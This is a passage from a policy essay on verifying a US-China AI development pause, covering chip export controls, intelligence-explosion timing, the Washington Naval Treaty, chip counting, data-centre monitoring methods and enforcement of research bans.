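In Gan's model, losing chips slows the follower's own research. If the follower starts six months behind and would take twelve months to catch up, slowing either that research or diffusion by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the full model, catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5 if the follower's own research is a quarter slower, and to 14.9 if diffusion is half as fast. Chip controls alone would therefore give Washington only weeks more, at least at the start of a pause. They could matter more later, because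 the window shrinks as the follower's research capacity grows.

American firms are also trying to reduce diffusion. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and firms now hide more of their models' reasoning. Washington tightened the rental rules within weeks. A sharp slowdown in Chinese progress this winter would therefore not be clear evidence that it depends heavily on American models, because the tighter rules could also have caused it.

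Controls also have drawbacks for an agreement. If Beijing expects them to widen the American lead, then like the follower in the second bargain above, it has a reason to race early, because waiting would leave it weaker. Controls also encourage Chinese firms to do without American hardware. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which would leave Washington with less to withhold.

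Easing the controls is one concession that might persuade Beijing to sign, but it would also give Washington less time to respond to a breach. Offering rented computing power would be safer than selling chips, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed, while a data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer the same day. However, the November rules restrict such rentals.

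### Dry tinder

Davidson's main objection to Plan A is a more alarming version of Gan's point about compute. The plan would pause progress in AI software around 2030, just before AI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), but countries would keep building data centres during the pause. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder.

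He reads the plan's figures as implying that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He says the plan's authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On those figures, an explosion that would have taken a year without the pause would be 25 times as fast if the agreement failed in 2033, taking about two weeks, and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040, taking less than a day.

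Kokotajlo gave a lower figure in an interview with Lawfare in August, saying that ten times the compute might mean three times the speed. That is close to Gan's square-root rule. At that rate, a year becomes about 40 days in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. The shortest of these times are hard to believe, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available. But even 40 days would leave little time for analysts to find a breach and ministers to agree on what they had found.

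Banned algorithms would also accumulate during the pause. Under Plan A, firms could keep inventing algorithms as long as they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More countries would also become able to attempt a breakout as the 2030s went on, and each would have a reason to move first because it would fear that another was about to.

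How much this matters depends on the danger without a pause. Davidson accepts that making an intelligence explosion faster does little extra harm if it would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. But if, without the pause, compute would have been too scarce for an explosion and the risk would have been 10 per cent, the pause could make things much worse.

Kokotajlo replies that the agreement should provide for destroying the new data centres if it breaks down, which would return both countries to roughly the compute they had when they signed. The section "Answering a breach" considers whether they would do it. But destroying chips would not remove the published methods, and Davidson expects a country that cheats to copy its best models elsewhere first.

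Kokotajlo has a stronger answer on secret projects. He told 80,000 Hours that people who fear a small hidden cluster must believe that rapid progress needs little compute. If they are right, the large open laboratories could now reach superintelligence within months, and an agreement is more urgent. If progress needs a lot of compute, a small cluster is not much of a threat for the first few years.

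A comment under the LessWrong post *introduction for and reactions to plan a* reports estimates from the plan's modelling. A covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of secretly matching top human experts before 2040. The chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then is nearer 50 per cent. On those figures, open collapse is the bigger worry, and if it happened, both governments could also use all the stored compute.

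Davidson leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Less compute would then be available if the agreement failed. He admits that developers short of compute may turn from large models that reason in readable text to smaller ones whose reasoning humans can't follow, and that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. His best argument is that governments that start by limiting chips can build more later, while those that start by building would have to demolish valuable data centres to change course. That seems a good reason for two governments that expect to distrust each other to limit chips first.

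### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers wanted a higher ratio, but the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower one because the United States could easily outbuild Japan, whose navy already took about a third of the national budget. At first, the treaty protected the country that was behind from a leader that was about to pull further ahead.

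The Washington Naval Treaty was due to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could then leave on two years' notice without giving a reason, as Finke notes. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to leave when that term ended. By then, its fleet had grown closer to the American one than the treaty ratio implied, because Japan had built nearly everything the treaties allowed and the United States had not.

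Japan's departure from the naval treaty only partly fits the pattern of a follower that complies until it has caught up. In 1934 Japan was still behind and had no prospect of matching American industry. The biggest change was in its politics. Officers who opposed the limits had forced the treaty's supporters out of senior posts, and they regarded a permanently inferior ratio as an insult. The LessWrong post reports a similar prediction about Beijing, that it might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject a deal that enshrined American superiority. Observers could have foreseen Japan's departure by watching who was being promoted in its navy, but not by estimating when it would catch up.

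The years after the treaty fit the theory better. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, then about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, would fall to around 30 per cent by 1944. If Japan was going to fight, every year of waiting made defeat more likely. The American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 also pushed Japan towards war, so the shift in naval power doesn't fully explain its attack that December, but Japan did behave like a country that expected only to get weaker.

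Cheating played a small part. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded their permitted weight, and American intelligence failed to discover before the war that the new battleship *Yamato* weighed nearly twice the old treaty limit. Neither failure did the United States much harm. The *Yamato* took four years to build, and by the time it was ready, American shipyards were turning out battleships too. With that long to respond, the United States could tolerate poor verification.

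Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. The period has to be short because the signatories may need to restart before a country outside the agreement can build a large data centre and overtake them. The fastest such project so far took about four months. But a short notice period also gives the remaining partner less time to prepare, and the country that is leaving can start preparing before it gives notice. The Japanese navy ordered design work on the *Yamato* two months before its government gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

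## Counting chips and checking what they are used for

Governments would have less time to correct a mistake under an AI agreement than they had under the Washington Naval Treaty, so each needs a fairly accurate idea of how many chips its rival has and what they are used for. Counting comes first, because even the best monitoring equipment is useless if the chips that matter are at sites where it isn't installed.

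### Counting the chips

A count usually starts with a declaration, in which each government lists its data centres and the number and type of chips in each. It then updates the list as chips arrive, move or wear out. The other side checks the list for mistakes, which is much easier than searching a whole country.

The United States and Russia counted nuclear weapons this way under the New START treaty, which came into force in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments compiled a database of their weapons and updated it every six months, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains. They used inspections to check it. Each side could carry out 18 a year, ten at sites with deployed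 weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads.

Checking one missile per visit was enough to make cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks in a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 in Russia, compared with 70 in four countries under the earlier START I treaty, which allowed 28 inspections a year. It estimated that each base visit under New START achieved as much as two START I inspections, so the 18 visits were equivalent to 28, or twice as many per site as under START I.

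Something similar could work for data centres, according to *Summary*, a short guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Inspectors would count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to show if any were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that such inspections could begin immediately. They also advised governments to concentrate on tracking chips, because secret data centres may be hard to find. A server with eight H100s is small enough to move on a trolley, unlike a missile silo, which takes a long time to build and is visible from orbit.

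Tracking chips is feasible because so few factories make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a million chips went to one country. If its government declares 960,000 and can show that 25,000 were scrapped, inspectors know that 15,000 are missing and can ask where they went.

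But production records can name the wrong customer. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies (the silicon pieces inside a chip) for Huawei's Ascend processors, although export rules barred it from supplying Huawei. Smugglers also took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to estimates by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, whose middle figure was 140,000. Chinese factories make AI chips as well, so Beijing would have to open their records too.

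Chips could help by reporting their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Extra delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could answer from a different device.

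Satellite images and electricity records work well for finding large sites. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. The substation and cooling equipment for that load are difficult to hide. The server room in the first section, with somewhat fewer than 1,000 H100s, would draw only about a megawatt, as many hospitals and factories do, and satellites would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors might notice that its chips were missing from the production records, but several hundred chips could easily be lost among honest errors in a count of millions.

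The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that an agreement could limit unmonitored chips to about 0.1 per cent of the world's compute. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the unmonitored chips would be equivalent to 20,000. A government that held all of them could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in about a day and a half, and match GPT-4's training run in a month. Counting chips therefore cannot enforce a cap that low on its own. It can still keep a secret project much smaller than the open projects it would have to overtake, since a laboratory with a million H100s would have fifty times as much compute as the secret project.

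### What happened to the START count

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused to take part. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin announced that both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible. Ten months later, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that no negotiations had begun with either Russia or China.

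Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a short declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* says the United States and Russia still carry out several older measures for avoiding accidents. It suggests that all three countries could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway, but warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

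For its last six years, the treaty limited warheads without anyone inspecting them. Both governments could tolerate this for a while, partly because they had nine years of inspections behind them and could still watch silos and bombers by satellite. A count of chips would go out of date much faster. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, three-quarters of a country's compute would be in chips no inspector had seen a year after inspections stopped, and fifteen-sixteenths after two years.

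### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose inspectors have a reliable list of chips, and the host (the government whose data centres they are visiting) says it uses them only for inference. The least intrusive way to test this is to measure power use from outside the building, which can help because training and inference usually draw power in different patterns. But a host can change the pattern. A researcher asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to train a model so that the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man, and it produced a decent likeness. Power readings can therefore show that a supposedly idle building is busy, but they are weak evidence of what the chips are doing.

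**Features built into chips.** Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, which seals off part of the machine so that even its owner can't see or alter the program running there. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program. Inspectors would not need to add any hardware, because Nvidia has included this feature since the H100. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

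The feature is much less ready for use in a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that it did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. The signed statement can also be trusted only as long as the key inside the chip stays secret. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China to defeat it.

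**Attached monitoring devices.** Inspectors could also bring their own equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor placed beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the host declared. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to add to existing chips in under two years, but the idea seems to have made little progress since 2024.

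Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a simpler device, a network tap on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside world. For each batch of traffic, the tap calculates a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Inspectors receive only the hash and can't reconstruct the traffic from it. The host keeps the traffic and can't later replace it with something more innocent, because the hash would no longer match.

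Telecoms companies and stock exchanges already use taps, and the Frankfurt exchange used 60 devices to capture and time its traffic. An AI agreement would need taps that can withstand a hostile government. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has built one at that scale, so the actual cost is unknown. The main weakness is that information can leave a building by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines, so the site also needs shielding and guards.

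**Limits on traffic between racks.** When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange their proposed changes to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange is a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Inference needs far less traffic because its inputs and outputs are mostly text. Inspectors could therefore slow training but still allow inference by removing the fast cables between racks (cabinets of servers) and capping the speed of the remaining connections. At ten megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send a terabyte that it might otherwise send in seconds.

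Scher and Thiergart consider capping communication especially promising because inspectors could probably do it with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. But nobody has measured how much it would slow frontier training, and developers have learned to train with much less communication. The developers of the Covenant-72B model compressed each exchange 146-fold and made one only every 30 steps. If that worked equally well for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, each five minutes of calculation would require about 46 minutes of sending data under the cap. Training would be roughly ten times slower, a serious handicap but well short of a ban. The cap would also have to be higher for services that handle a lot of video.

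**Memory wipes.** A rack with a slow connection could still train a model by itself for a while and store the results. Regularly wiping its memory would destroy them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how a hardware engineering firm tested this. Inspectors send the machine a starting number, from which it calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply, which is too short to recalculate the answer. A machine that replies correctly in time has no room left for anything else.

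Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 chips that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200s would take 43 minutes without disks. Doing this every day would take up 3 per cent of the tray's working time. Disks are much slower to wipe. The firm's one-terabyte test disk had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but averaged about 160 and took over an hour and a half to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than a day, so regular wipes may be practical only if data centres keep their disks outside the racks. Inspectors would also have to wipe all the connected devices at the same time, and a little memory, such as the part that holds the machine's basic software, would always be left unwiped.

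**Recomputing a sample.** Once taps have recorded hashes of all the traffic, inspectors can choose some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The host feeds this data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, rerun the work and compare the results. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future detection methods as well as current ones.

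The sample can be tiny. If a share p of the records is illicit and each check recognises an illicit record, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten billion records as for a hundred thousand. Cankaya gives figures for other cases.

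| Random checks | Chance of finding a breach if 1 per cent of records are illicit | If 0.1 per cent are illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 300 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95 per cent |

Whether a 1 per cent share matters depends on the size of the site. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it is the work of a thousand chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ cap in a month. But inspectors making 300 checks a day would almost certainly catch even a 0.1 per cent breach if it lasted a month. For chips that inspectors know about, that detection rate is far higher than the one finding every 31 months that deters cheating in Gan's example.

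The formula assumes that every check works. As with site visits, if checks miss half of all violations, twice as many are needed, but false alarms may be a bigger problem. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a fault, 300 checks a day will raise a false alarm on about a quarter of days. The two governments would therefore need an agreed way to investigate failures before anyone announced a breach. Cankaya does not specify this procedure, and points out that a host could also blame a real violation on a fault.

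Faults are likely because AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of one small model by recording details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that making its training exactly repeatable slows it by about 5 per cent. Extending this to all the software in a large data centre would be much harder, since a single unpredictable component can prevent an exact match and every update would need new tests.

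When inspectors rerun a computation, they also have to recognise whether it is training. One approach is to limit the data and computation that any single result may depend on. An approved model can produce an answer from a few megabytes of input, whereas the final version of a model trained on a trillion tokens depends on about a million times as much data.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A host could use one to prove that an approved model produced a certain answer without showing anyone the model, the question or the answer. Inspectors would not need a sealed room or any computer that handles the host's secrets.

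These proofs are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through 2,048 tokens. The pass itself should take about half a second, so the proof takes well over a thousand times as long. Proving only a sample of requests makes this practical. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would need about 1,000 chips, or half a per cent of the fleet.

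Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they mature. They are hard to apply to the rounding that AI chips do. Most proof systems hide a model's parameters but reveal its general design, and mistakes in the proof software have let people prove false statements. Like recomputation, the proofs cover only work that the taps have recorded.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

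A government that intends to comply may still refuse these checks, because the openness each side needs to see that the other is complying can also help a rival plan an attack or catch up. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). If even the least intrusive inspection that would reveal cheating is dangerous to the state that accepts it, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

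In Gan's payoffs, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. If inspections strong enough to deter cheating would reveal secrets worth 2, both countries would refuse them. They might accept lighter inspections that revealed secrets worth only 0.5, but those would not deter cheating. Better technology makes a deal possible if it allows the stronger inspections to reveal no more than the lighter ones would.

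Coe and Vaynman found evidence for the argument in the Cold War, the arms races between the two world wars, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi officials complained for years that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam had a lot to hide, but an honest government in his position would have had the same complaint.

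Even a basic declaration about AI can be sensitive. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the location or capacity of chips could reveal other strategic information. China has resisted similar openness about its nuclear forces, which are smaller than America's. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the United States pressed China for more transparency in arms control talks in November 2023 and got little.

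The methods for checking use differ in how much they reveal and in whose equipment each government has to trust.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What inspectors must trust | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Which program ran | The chip's maker and its secret keys | The same |
| Traffic limits | That traffic stayed below the cap | Their own meters and guards | That the meters do not copy the traffic |
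| Memory wipes | That the memory was full of random numbers | Their own timing and checking equipment | Very little, since its data never leaves |
| Taps and recomputation | Whether sampled work matched the declaration | Their own taps and computers | That nothing but the agreed result gets out |
| Taps and zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the claim is true | Their own taps and the mathematics | That the taps send only hashes |

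Traffic limits and memory wipes look easiest to accept because the technology is relatively simple and inspectors don't need to see code, models or customers' questions. Recomputation allows more precise checks, but it involves putting a rival's computer in the same room as the host's most valuable data.

Under Cankaya's solution, neither side has to trust the other's computer. At least three machines, supplied by the host, the inspecting state and a third party, receive the same data and do the same work. A result leaves the room only if every machine produces it, and the host can read everything that goes out. Both sides have to trust the parts that copy and direct the signals, but these are simple pieces of optical fibre that either side can inspect under a microscope.

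Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but about 11 megabytes could still leak each day. That is several thousand pages of text, more than enough to describe a new training method. The sealed room therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. It may be as small as three racks, so guards could watch it closely.

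Harack proposes doing this work in a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. One jointly guarded building would be easier to protect than a sealed room at every site, but the host would have to send its data there. Cankaya prefers to keep the data inside the host's own facility, even if it is encrypted. Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a host that saw them in advance could train its model to pass them.

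### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A dispute between Beijing and Nvidia in the summer of 2025 showed how little two rivals can prove to each other about a chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale to China in April and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to track or control the chips.

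The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported AI chips. Their bills were meant to catch smugglers, but tracking could also help verify a treaty. To Beijing, it looked like a way for Washington to find Chinese data centres and perhaps switch them off. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that such features would help hackers. China published no evidence for its suspicion, and its authorities later discouraged firms from buying the chips.

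Beijing may have been partly looking for a reason to favour Huawei. But Nvidia could not settle the matter, because nobody can show that a modern processor has no hidden functions. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing its layout or adding circuits. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for three decades, and the only electronics they have built that both sides trust do extremely simple tasks.

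Washington would be just as suspicious of a monitoring chip from Huawei. An agreement that relied on features built into AI chips would therefore favour the country whose companies made them, at least in the eyes of the other. The suspicion would be greater if the chips could also be disabled remotely, which the section "Answering a breach" discusses. Equipment that each side makes for itself avoids this problem.

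### What could start now

Experts disagree widely about when strong verification will be possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for monitoring through chip hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The three most detailed studies of verification differ less than that range suggests, and mainly on how much access governments are likely to allow.

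Scher and Thiergart thought verification was probably feasible for many agreements even if governments needed it very soon. They said most of the technical methods required years of research, but giving inspectors access could often make up for this. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, install cameras and look at some of the code have less need for a perfect monitoring device.

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues found that governments could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem difficult by assuming that a treaty might have to cover intelligence agencies and armed forces, that developers could train large models across many small sites, and that algorithms would improve quickly. Under those assumptions, inspectors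 can't simply look at the code. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. The first uses security features in the chips, the next two use separate devices attached to the chips, and the last three depend on people, including whistleblowers (covered in the next section). Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

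Several layers together make up for weakness in each. If each of the six layers had only a 20 per cent chance of catching a breach, and they failed independently, together they would have a 74 per cent chance. But the first three cover only chips that inspectors know about. If the breach happened in an undeclared building, those three would all fail and the chance would drop to 49 per cent, and five more years of work on monitoring devices would not raise it.

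Engineers have begun to build the devices. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo Design is building a pilot system that uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. Both projects are far smaller than a commercial data centre, but their results should be better evidence than the earlier forecasts.

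A government negotiating this winter could therefore ask for declarations, production records, human inspectors and cameras now, and perhaps traffic limits soon after. It should not yet rely on recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs to enforce a cap on training. Counting chips is the most urgent step, because inspectors will have to use old paperwork to trace every chip sold before the count begins.

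## Checking research and models, which are harder to count

A government could count every chip correctly and still misjudge its rival, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. The most optimistic estimate in the previous section left 0.1 per cent of the world's compute unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g every year, a hidden share s of today's compute will do as much as all of it does now after

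t = ln(1/s)/ln(g) years.

With s at 0.001 and efficiency tripling every year, that is ln 1000/ln 3, or about 6.3 years.

### How quickly hidden chips become more useful

Tripling is towards the low end of recent estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four measurements into an estimate of about 2.5 times a year, based mainly on how much compute a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a science test. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers the compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached, which is closest to what a hidden project would be doing.

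| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 0.1 per cent of compute matches today's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 7.5 (16.4 to 3.4) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 3 (10 to 1.8) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.7 |

The estimates measure different things, and the data are also poor. Many firms keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on the tests that would allow comparisons over many years. Given this uncertainty, a negotiator would be wise to plan for two or three years rather than six.

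The arithmetic matters most under a pause or a cap, when a hidden project can catch up with the legal laboratories by reaching the level at which they stopped. If they kept improving, a hidden project with a thousandth of their compute would stay far behind.

Very small projects may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a network design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The transformer helps more at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in tiny training runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is far beyond the scale of those runs. This makes a student with a few chips less worrying, but a government with 20,000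 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in a few hours.

A hidden project might also use AI to do its research. Tadepalli asks when progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In recent years efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research effort by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to produce the next doubling. AI must also take over research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work will slow progress. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. If they do hold, a secret programme could speed up without adding chips or researchers, so counting them would not reveal the acceleration.

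Such a programme would first need a model that is good at AI research, which it could steal instead of training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments could not undo the creation of a dangerous model, because nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants to stop development before such models exist, but that option is disappearing as laboratories hand more of their research to AI. He also thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

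### Checking limits on research

Aaron Scher, who led the treaty draft described in the first section, has since examined how governments might enforce its research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Enforcement is hard because early experiments need so little equipment. About half of the new methods behind the well-known models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number the treaty would let anyone own without declaring them.

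Methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a researcher eventually has to test them on more chips. Inspectors could review the training code at declared data centres and look for methods that nobody used before the ban. A cheat could still use a forbidden discovery on hidden chips, but not on the largest clusters.

The number of people who could make such discoveries is also limited. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them.

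| Method | What it could catch | What it would probably miss | Cost in secrecy and freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Colleagues whose accounts conflict, or experts who have changed jobs without explanation | Well-rehearsed staff, and people inspectors have never heard of | The rival learns who the best researchers are, and innocent people face questioning |
| Staff and experiment records | Missing people and unexplained computing | Work that nobody wrote down, or a second set of books | Firms reveal their plans and employees lose privacy |
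| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects that nobody suspected | Projects with few staff, or loyal or frightened ones | Little for most people, though a witness may bring out unrelated secrets |
| Resident auditors and code review | Forbidden experiments at declared laboratories | Anything done elsewhere | Trade secrets are at risk and researchers work under constant watch |
| Searches of suspected sites | Papers, code and undeclared chips | Whatever the host removes first | Inspectors may see military secrets, and police gain a pretext for raids |
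| Intelligence | Unusual hiring, chip rentals and messages | Small projects that stay off outside networks | Wider surveillance, and evidence that a government can't show without losing its source |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He cites the American financial regulator as a model for rewards. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that an offer of asylum could cover the informant's family. This would matter a great deal to a Chinese engineer, because money paid in America is of little use while relatives remain in China.

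Interviews have a similar weakness. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might supervise the interviews to prevent abuse, but a researcher is unlikely to describe a secret state project in front of a state official. Private interviews would be much more useful, but Beijing would have good reason to fear that the Americans were using them to recruit spies.

The precedent for searches is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the host country in principle can't refuse. No country has ever demanded one, and the American law described earlier allows the president to refuse anyway. An AI agreement that copied this provision would include a power that has never been tested.

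Declared laboratories are easier to watch. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could place inspectors at the leading developers in the same way. An AI system could read all the developers' code and report only suspected violations, so that no foreign inspector saw the rest. Both sides would have to trust that system to recognise a forbidden experiment and resist attempts to fool it. They would also need proof that it had read all the code.

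Some of these tools could do harm even if they worked. Scher warns that governments might use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A register of AI researchers, with monitoring software on their devices and a censor for their papers, would be useful to any security service. Censorship would also be challenged in court in the United States. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

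A ban could still achieve a lot without catching everyone, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher speculatively estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the three years in the table, which assume Epoch AI's rate of progress, would become 30. They would become nine and a half if progress slowed only with the square root of effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Neither figure applies to a government that recruits a large secret team of its own, or one that replaces the team with AI systems, which won't defect and which inspectors can't usefully interview.

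### Making the research visible instead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all the code, experiments and results of every frontier laboratory would become public at once. Firms would do this research in special data centres monitored by both governments. Models' parameters would stay inside, and the centres could send out only about a megabyte of data a second, all of it copied to a public archive. The best open models occupy about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a thief who controlled the whole connection could remove one in about 12 days. Someone would therefore also have to search the archive for disguised pieces of a model.

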